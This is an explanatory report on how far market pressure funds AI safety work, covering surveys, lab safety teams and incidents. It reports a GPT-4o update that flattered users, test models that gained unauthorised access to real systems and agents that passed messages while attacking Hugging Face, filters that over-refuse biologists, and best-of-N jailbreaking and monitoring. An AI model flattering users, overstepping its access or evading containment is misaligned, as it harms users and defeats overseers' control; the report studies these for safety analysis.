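Zou's survey included an experiment with 1,999 US users of AI assistants. Each user was shown six pairs of hypothetical subscriptions and chose one or neither from each pair. The subscriptions varied in price and in three other features: whether people reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou estimated how strongly each feature affected the choices and divided this by the effect of one dollar in price.

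| Feature | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value users placed on avoiding human review rose to $15.24. These are stated preferences, and people often say they would pay more than they actually do. Only 18% of users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The study also isn't academic, since Zou works for a company called Profound.

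The result is also bad for catastrophic safety, because users would pay most to avoid human review of their conversations, which labs may need to catch dangerous misuse. For example, labs sometimes need people to read a suspicious conversation to decide whether the user is a biology student or is trying to make a weapon.

Users seem to reward assistants they trust. Among 592 people who ranked both assistants, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT. But 76% of Claude's users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Good experiences with Claude may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to choose it. Either explanation could be true even if users know nothing about Anthropic's work on catastrophic risks.

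A survey about AI agents, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), also links trust to payment. A one-unit increase in trust multiplied the odds that someone was willing to pay a monthly fee by 1.52, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 60%. Among people who would pay something, trust was not significantly related to the amount. This suggests that trust helps a lab gain customers more than it helps the lab charge them higher prices.

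Researchers could test this with real purchases. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants bid for weekly subscriptions to AI models. If a bid at least matched the cost of providing a randomly selected model, the participant got access at that cost. Bidding more or less than the subscription was worth to them could only hurt participants, so they had a reason to bid honestly. The experiment concerned personalised models, but the same method could measure what people would pay for an independent safety audit. Studies of business buyers would matter even more, since businesses bring in most of Anthropic's revenue.

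People may also prefer to get safety through regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 respondents chose between hypothetical rules for AI. They were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a rule if its stated aim was safety, and 2.9 points less likely if technology companies were in charge of it. These results are consistent with people wanting protection from catastrophes but not expecting their own purchases to provide it.

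Share prices offer indirect evidence. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of AI risk and measured how each company's shares moved with the news. If investors demand compensation for a risk, the shares most exposed to it should earn higher returns on average. Only news about misinformation showed this pattern reliably, with an extra return of about 0.5% a month, which Shen attributes to changes in AI policy. News about malicious use showed no reliable effect. The articles didn't yield a usable measure for failures of AI systems themselves.

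Investors react to AI failures that have already happened. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21%, adjusted for wider market movements. It covers only five firms, so one bad case could dominate the average. Both studies cover only visible failures, and only at companies that use AI rather than the labs that train it.

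### Which catastrophic safety work buyers would fund

The table is a judgement based on who bears the harm and what buyers can see.

| Safety work | Would buyers pay for it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping agents within their instructions | Yes | Buyers lose money when an agent oversteps |
| Resisting attempts to hijack a model | Yes | It protects buyers' files and accounts |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Partly | The same security can protect buyers' data |
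| Refusing to help with weapons | Very little | Others bear the harm, and mistaken refusals annoy honest buyers |
| Monitoring customers for misuse | Very little | Many users would pay to avoid human review |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities or hidden aims | Very little | Buyers can't judge the results |
| Safeguards on models used only inside the lab | No | These models have no buyers |
| Delaying a release for more tests | No | Buyers want the better model sooner |

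Even when buyers want safety work, they may stop paying for it too early. Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a year, and each serious error costs the company $1,000. Reducing the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 saves the company $9,900 a year. Reducing it by another factor of 100 saves only $99 more, so the company has little reason to pay for that improvement. But if a million companies use the agent this much, an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would still cause 100,000 serious errors a year, and some of them could harm people far outside the companies using it.

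Governments are the only large buyers with a reason to pay for the safety of people outside the transaction, because they are responsible for their whole populations. A government could refuse to buy from any lab that won't allow inspection of its dangerous-capability tests and internal safeguards. In 2026, the Pentagon instead used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions.

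## What product safety teams do, and which risks reach them

Product safety teams do most of the safety work that buyers reward. They decide what customers may do with a model, train it to refuse the rest, and handle problems after release. They hear from dissatisfied customers every day, so if market pressure makes any kind of AI safety work effective, it should be this kind.

### From usage rules to repairs

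Suppose a lab is preparing a new chatbot and wants to keep people from using it for fraud. The table follows that work through one release. Labs divide these jobs differently, so the table describes a typical case rather than any one company.

| Step | What the team does about fraud | How outside pressure reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | Bans scams, but lets a bank write fake scam emails to train its staff | Customers ask for exceptions, and lawyers ask for wider bans after a lawsuit |
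| Training | Rewards the model for refusing to write scams and for answering harmless requests that look similar | Complaints about bad answers and needless refusals become new training examples |
| Filters | Runs separate software that blocks suspicious requests and answers | Customers who leave over wrong refusals give the team a reason to loosen the filters |
| Adversarial testing | Asks staff and outsiders to trick the model into writing a scam | Tricks that users post online go into the next round of tests |
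| Launch review | Presents the test results to the managers who decide on release | A recent scandal makes a delay easier to defend, and a rival's release makes it harder |
| Abuse monitoring | Looks for accounts that produce scams in bulk | Banks and police report scams the lab has missed |
| Repair | Closes accounts, changes the model's instructions, retrains it or withdraws it | Press coverage and cancellations affect how fast this happens |

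Complaints are a biased sample of the mistakes. A bank that can't get its training emails written will complain the same day and may try a rival. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scam email probably doesn't know which model wrote it, so the lab never hears from her. A team that relied only on complaints would therefore keep loosening its rules.

Abuse monitoring corrects for some of this. In a September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes misuse it found between December 2025 and August 2026 and tries to estimate how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation. The August 2026 text of the company's safety framework, in a copy kept by ConductAtlas, provides for regular filter updates that draw on monitoring, past incidents, adversarial testing and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws.

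Labs make both commercial and safety judgements when they review a model for launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed ChatGPT updates at the time. Automated tests measured skills and personality, and experienced staff chatted with the model in what they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations looked for dangerous behaviour, and A/B tests measured how a small number of users reacted to the new model. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to stop a release. A model could therefore pass the review even if it was bad for ordinary users.

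### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, then its main chat model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two explanations, a short one titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a longer one on May 2. Most of what outsiders know comes from these accounts.

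OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

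Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal has weight w and user ratings have weight 1 − w, training favours the frank answer when

8w + 5(1 − w) > 5w + 9(1 − w)

This simplifies to w > 4/7, or about 57%. Suppose w starts at 90%, and two changes to the training each lower it by 20 percentage points. Either change alone leaves w at 70%, and the frank answer still scores higher, 7.1 to 6.2, so an engineer who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong. Both changes together lower w to 50%, and the flattering answer then scores higher, 7.0 to 6.5.

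OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the launch process tested for neither. Despite a few testers' unease, the company released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

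The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users posted screenshots of the fawning replies. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

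OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give its testers' impressions more weight and might let volunteers try some updates early. These are promises about internal decisions, so outsiders can't easily check whether managers keep them when a rival has just released something better.

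Market pressure did some good in this episode, since public ridicule got a bad product withdrawn in under a week, faster than any regulator would have managed. But users' preferences had also helped cause the fault, and managers then took those preferences as a reason to release the product. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction in future. That should help more with flattery that users tire of than with flattery they keep enjoying.

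### Users in distress

For some people the consequences were much worse than embarrassing screenshots. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode was a response to a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". Someone in that state may be a very satisfied customer who uses the product for hours a day, rates its answers highly and never complains.

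In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. A rate that looks negligible in a launch review can therefore involve hundreds of thousands of people. The figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since any group of 800 million includes many people in crisis.

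Commercial targets can conflict with safety work. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told staff the month before that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One of the goals set at the time was to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A target like this is ordinary for a consumer business and doesn't require a team to make anyone dependent, but a lonely person's frequent visits still count as a success under it.

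Lawsuits give a lab a reason to care about users who don't complain. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also alleged that OpenAI had compressed its safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Other plaintiffs filed seven more suits in November, and by the end of 2025 no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable.

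OpenAI launched parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued, and soon afterwards set up a council of outside experts on well-being. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the lawsuit influenced these decisions. If it did, the feedback was still slow, since GPT-4o had been on the market for 15 months when the family sued. OpenAI took less than a week to withdraw the version that embarrassed it in public.

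### Grok's sexualised images

Market pressure can be expected to keep a product safe only if the people it harms are customers, or if customers mind the harm to others. Many of the victims of Grok, xAI's chatbot, were people in other users' photographs. Around the turn of 2026, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to edit pictures of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or with even less clothing. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

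This product failure was publicly visible and drew strong complaints. On January 9, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make the images, but X was now charging for the ability to make them. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general announced another on January 14. The same day, X said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users.

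The order of events suggests that public anger alone produced a partial fix, and that X made a fuller one when it risked losing access to whole countries. X might have made the fuller fix without the authorities, since advertisers and app stores also dislike this kind of scandal. The harm was an externality, because the users who made the images got what they wanted and the harm fell on other people. This was true even though the harm came from an ordinary consumer product and everyone could see it.

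Market pressure therefore seems to make companies fix product faults quickly when customers notice and dislike them, but it is much less effective when customers enjoy the fault or when it harms someone else.

### Filters against biological weapons

The same team may also run tools meant to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that check conversations with Claude and block help with biological weapons, among other things. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts to 4.4% in its automated tests.

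The filters make computing more expensive for paying customers and sometimes block their innocent questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters increased computing by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

Anthropic puts the extra computing for the next version at about 1%, much less than before. *Constitutional Classifiers++* attributes the saving largely to checking in two stages. A classifier that uses little computing screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses much more. For illustration, suppose the first check adds 0.5% to the computing for an exchange and the second adds 25%. If 2% of exchanges go on to the second check, the average extra computing is 0.5% + 2% × 25% = 1%. Some of the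 new classifiers are also linear probes, which perform a simple calculation on the main model's internal states and so need very little computing of their own.

The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic. The earlier figure of 0.38% isn't strictly comparable, because it was an increase over an unfiltered model in a small sample, but Anthropic says wrong refusals have become much rarer.

Tom's Hardware's upper estimate is that Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026. If filters had covered all of it, they would have added roughly $570 million at the old rate and $24 million at the new one. The old filters would have given a rival without them a real price advantage, but the new ones give it almost none. A lab can now provide this protection without most buyers noticing. Research that makes a safeguard cheaper may therefore do more to keep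 it in use than persuading customers to value it.

A low average refusal rate can hide a small group of users who are refused often. Suppose 1 exchange in 1,000 comes from a working biologist and all the refusals fall on biologists. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then block half of their requests. Anthropic's strongest models have very broad biology filters, which thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls "draconian". The company has loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models this year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Complaints from scientists are one plausible reason, though better filters could also justify the change.

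Nearly all these performance figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in their looking good. Mowshowitz notes that the UK AI Security Institute appears to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods, so the company's own tests probably overstate how hard the filters are to bypass.

### The dispute over stored conversations

Filters check a conversation as it happens, but some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one works. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 500 succeeds about 92% of the time. To spot the pattern, a lab has to keep the requests for a while and compare them.

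Many business customers had bought an arrangement called zero data retention, under which Anthropic processed their prompts and Claude's answers without storing them. On June 9, 2026, the company ended this arrangement for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days on every platform. A small group of approved reviewers could read a conversation only if the system flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations for safety purposes.

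Anthropic wrote that the policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as Metz quotes it in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI didn't follow; it announced its own version of zero retention in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

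Customers mostly accepted the security argument, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that storage made Anthropic another company holding their secrets. They would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules. Banks and law firms also have to control who sees privileged or non-public information, and an Anthropic reviewer wouldn't be authorized to see it.

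In September, Anthropic announced a compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets a customer keep the stored conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software checks for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons, and alerts the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic says more than 100 customers helped design it, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security points out that this was a self-selected group of large buyers.

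An early version became available on November 23. Metz reports that data from Mythos and Fable must still be stored for 30 days, but customers can now store it on their side. The software occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. Anthropic also receives an alert, but can't see the conversation that triggered it. The June rule still applies to subscribers who aren't enterprise customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

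How much protection Anthropic gave up depends on who the attacker is. If a thief uses a bank's stolen password, or an AI agent starts damaging the bank's systems, the bank wants to know and is well placed to respond. But if the customer itself is the attacker, or an attacker works on its security team, the alert goes to the wrong people. Anthropic then has to decide, without being able to read the evidence, whether to cut off a paying customer. An attacker who spreads requests across several companies' accounts may also be harder to catch when each company's records are stored separately.

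The waiting period is harder to defend. Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, while it built the new system. For nearly three months, these customers could use the models without the storage that Anthropic had said it needed to detect sophisticated attacks. Large regulated companies are unlikely to be planning such attacks, which reduces the concern, but Anthropic had cited stolen passwords as one of the main dangers, and an attacker could use one to get into such a company's account.

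The commercial damage is uncertain. Anthropic discusses the retention problem in its prospectus, and thezvi lists it among the reasons for the weak third quarter, along with models that compared less well with rivals'. The published revenue figures don't show how much each contributed. The documents do indicate that customers objected, a rival offered them what they wanted, and Anthropic responded to this market pressure by moving the data and the human review to the customer while keeping the automated monitoring.

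### Harm that no customer reports

Product safety teams organise their work around releases, so they can miss what a model does before release. In April 2026, a Claude model under test gained unauthorised access to a real computer system, the earliest of three such incidents. Nobody at Anthropic noticed for about three months. The company began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office that summarises Anthropic's answers to Congress. Casar's office, a critic, argues that nothing in those answers suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the problem. In one incident, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its environment was real, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The tests involved no customers, who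 would have reported such behaviour to the lab at once.

Some models are never released. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company uses internally and has no plans to sell. The Next Web reports that Model 2 hasn't been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release. Anthropic may have good reasons to keep it in-house, including safety, but because the model has no buyers, any pressure to make it safe has to come from inside the company or from government.

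The same report revealed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the biological filters didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers for training. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic says many of the checks could not have stopped even a less capable would-be attacker.

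Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from adversarial testing. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 testing transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

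In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a separate lapse on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biological filters. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. The other lapse, in which filters were missing, had lasted eleven months. A biologist whom a filter wrongly blocks has a reason to write to the lab, but none of those 50,000 people had any reason to think something was wrong, because the model simply answered them.

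## Teams and budgets for catastrophic risk

A team that studies whether future models might deceive their developers has more trouble showing results than a team that fights fraud, which can tell executives how many scams it stopped and which customers stayed. The deception team has no customers to point to, and if it succeeds, the harm it worked to prevent doesn't occur. The lab funds its work from the same research budget as the next model, and the amount depends on what executives believe, what researchers demand and what governments might require.

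Labs publish very little about the size of their catastrophic-risk teams. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies how many technical staff worked on their safety teams. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and that team works on product safety. Most of what outsiders know about how labs staff catastrophic-risk work comes from OpenAI, where teams have repeatedly and publicly closed or changed leadership.

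### From Superalignment to Preparedness

In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI* describes the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing power over four years, which would be a larger commitment because labs' computing power grows so quickly. For example, if a lab has secured 100 units and spreads 20 of them over four years, the team gets 5 units a year. Once the lab uses 1,000 units a year, that is only 0.5% of its compute.

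TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023) reports that OpenAI had replaced its trust and safety division with three teams by the end of 2023. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed the models' risks, and Superalignment worked on longer-term safety.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. OpenAI then closed the team and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Some members did move to other teams, but integration doesn't address Leike's complaint about resources. Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised 20% of compute, as *Miles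 Brundage resigned from OpenAI* recounts.

Smaller changes followed. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry out of a senior safety role and gave his duties in that role to another team. In October, Miles Brundage resigned and OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. OpenAI presented his departure as a chance to do independent policy research. In April 2025, after the head of Preparedness had stepped down, a spokesperson said that the leader of an internal advisory group was effectively running all the governance work. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised on safety or who was working on it.

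OpenAI disbanded another group, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reports that its members got other roles and that its leader became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation.

The most serious dispute is over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed the company's models for catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI called the change part of a "streamlining process" before its planned share listing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Altman had asked staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

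OpenAI denied the Financial Times report on August 18, but the newspaper did not withdraw its story. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in different teams now handle different risks, so they disagree mainly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to studying AI that improves itself.

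### Closing a team and moving its duties

A catastrophic-risk team gives a lab people with time for the work, a dedicated budget, someone who sees all the risks together, and a leader who can object to a release. When a lab closes the team and moves its duties elsewhere, the work may continue without some of these. An expert on biological weapons who joins a model-building team can still run the same tests, but her new manager may also be responsible for shipping the model on time.

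Spreading the work out also has advantages. The Next Web notes that a central team can become a place where warnings get filed and forgotten, while experts who sit with the engineers can influence a model during its development. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence for this. Preparedness still existed when OpenAI staff first saw agents leaving each other messages, yet the information did not reach the right people in time.

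It is also possible that a better-connected central team would have noticed the pattern. OpenAI has since added formal safety reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, says that a model needs one before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. If reviewers have enough time and authority to fail a model, it matters less which team they belong to. The company has not published how many people do the reviews.

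### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He suspected the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

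OpenAI replied on October 9 that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in an open letter, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. The Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, which doesn't describe the breach.

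The Wall Street Journal later reported that the dismissals grew out of a leak investigation. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk among other topics, thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because OpenAI gave each researcher a different one in simultaneous meetings. But the three could also have broken the same policy in different ways. In April 2024, OpenAI had already fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on it, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

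Outsiders can't determine who is right without knowing what the three fired researchers shared. Whatever the motive for the firings, a strict policy on sensitive information affects safety researchers more than most staff, since they often need to show outsiders how a model fails. If they don't know what they may share, it is safer to share less. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the researchers' letter warned that the dismissals had already had this effect on former colleagues.

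David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at about the same time and called for a change of culture across the industry. Mowshowitz points out in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson worries mostly about ordinary harms rather than extinction, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as a dispute about distant scenarios.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but so far it hasn't. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups to assess its safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that they get less access than Altman pledged in September. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.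 Its assessment will therefore depend partly on how freely the remaining staff feel able to talk.

### What the compute figures measure

Labs have published a few percentages that seem to show how much of their computing power goes to safety. They measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20% (2023) | Share of the compute secured by July 2023, to be used over four years | A promise that OpenAI reportedly didn't keep |
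| Anthropic, about 6% (2026) | Safety's share of compute for AI research and development | Covers one week in July |
| Anthropic, about 12% (2026) | The same share, for research led by AI | Covers only part of the research |
| OpenAI, about 20% (2026) | Extra compute for monitoring, relative to the activity it monitors | Not a share of total compute |
| OpenAI, 5–10% (2026) | Compute moved to safety | Doesn't show how much safety had before |

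OpenAI's 20% figure, the easiest to misread, is the extra compute that monitoring adds to the activity being monitored. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company introduced this monitoring after the Hugging Face incident and said it would not bill customers for it. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that OpenAI is not devoting 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment. A 20% overhead would add 2% to a lab's total compute if the monitored activity used 10% of that total, and 10% if it used half. OpenAI's 20% could therefore be a smaller or larger commitment than Anthropic's 6%.

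The Anthropic figure allows a rough estimate in dollars. Tom's Hardware gave a minimum of $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and six percent of that would be about $360 million. This assumes that the July week was typical and that both figures count the same activities, but neither assumption is certain.

Even comparable percentages would be a poor measure of effort, because some kinds of safety work need far more computing than others. Preparing for a biological attack mostly takes experts' time, while monitoring millions of agents mostly takes computing. The percentage can also fall when safety work improves. Anthropic's newer biological filters use far less computing than the old ones, so a lab judged by compute would have looked worse after improving them.

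An experiment at Anthropic in April 2026 shows how much research a small budget can buy. Nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, which would be too little to show up as a percentage of Anthropic's total. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The result comes from one task that suited automatic scoring, so it doesn't show that safety research in general has become this cheap.

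The percentages also depend on what a lab counts as safety. Training like InstructGPT's serves both safety and sales, so a lab could assign the whole cost to either. A lab may also pay for a safeguard and not use it. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that labs had often not switched on their safeguards for models in internal use (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

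Compute still limits safety work. Leike's team could not test its ideas on large models without it, however talented its researchers were. A better account of a lab's effort would combine compute with other measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests several, including how researchers spend their time. For work on catastrophic risk, it would also help to know how often a safety team asked for compute and didn't get it.

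Dollar figures are just as scarce. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research run by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That is less than two hours of revenue at the $40 billion annual rate OpenAI had passed by August. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has promised at least $1 billion within a year, but this also covers other causes, such as health.

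### What corporate safety researchers publish

Published papers also indicate where the effort goes. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) collected papers on large-scale misuse and accidents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted 80 papers into nine approaches and considered what incentive a company had to pursue each one, regardless of how much it had published.

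The review found few or no papers on three approaches to safety, and concluded that companies were unlikely to gain much more incentive to work on them. The first, safety by design, means building systems that are inherently safe, for example with mathematical proofs of how they will behave. The second, multi-agent safety, addresses risks from AI systems that interact. The third uses model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study misalignment.

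The forecast has been partly right. Model organisms have since become an important tool, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes them as part of the infrastructure for testing alignment methods. The lack of multi-agent safety work looks harmful in hindsight, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face got as far as they did by sharing what they learned. A commercial incentive for this work appeared only after an incident. OpenAI now has its strongest models try to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from, to test its containment.

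*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared safety and reliability research from five companies with that from six US universities. It covered 1,178 papers, selected from 9,439 on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. Corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, while problems after release, such as bias, received less attention. The review also found research gaps in areas including medicine, finance and products designed to be addictive.

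This doesn't fit well with the simple view that labs neglect catastrophic risks in favour of customers' problems. One explanation is that alignment research also improves products. Another is that labs study problems after release but keep the results private, because a paper on how a chatbot harms its users could help someone suing the company. Paper counts can't distinguish between these explanations. They also omit security research that a lab has good reason to keep from attackers, and they give a minor paper the same weight as a breakthrough.

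### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index, which compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, in July 2026. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3 from public documents, press reports, benchmarks and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within an area, so each expert decided how much weight to give each one. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

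| Lab | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
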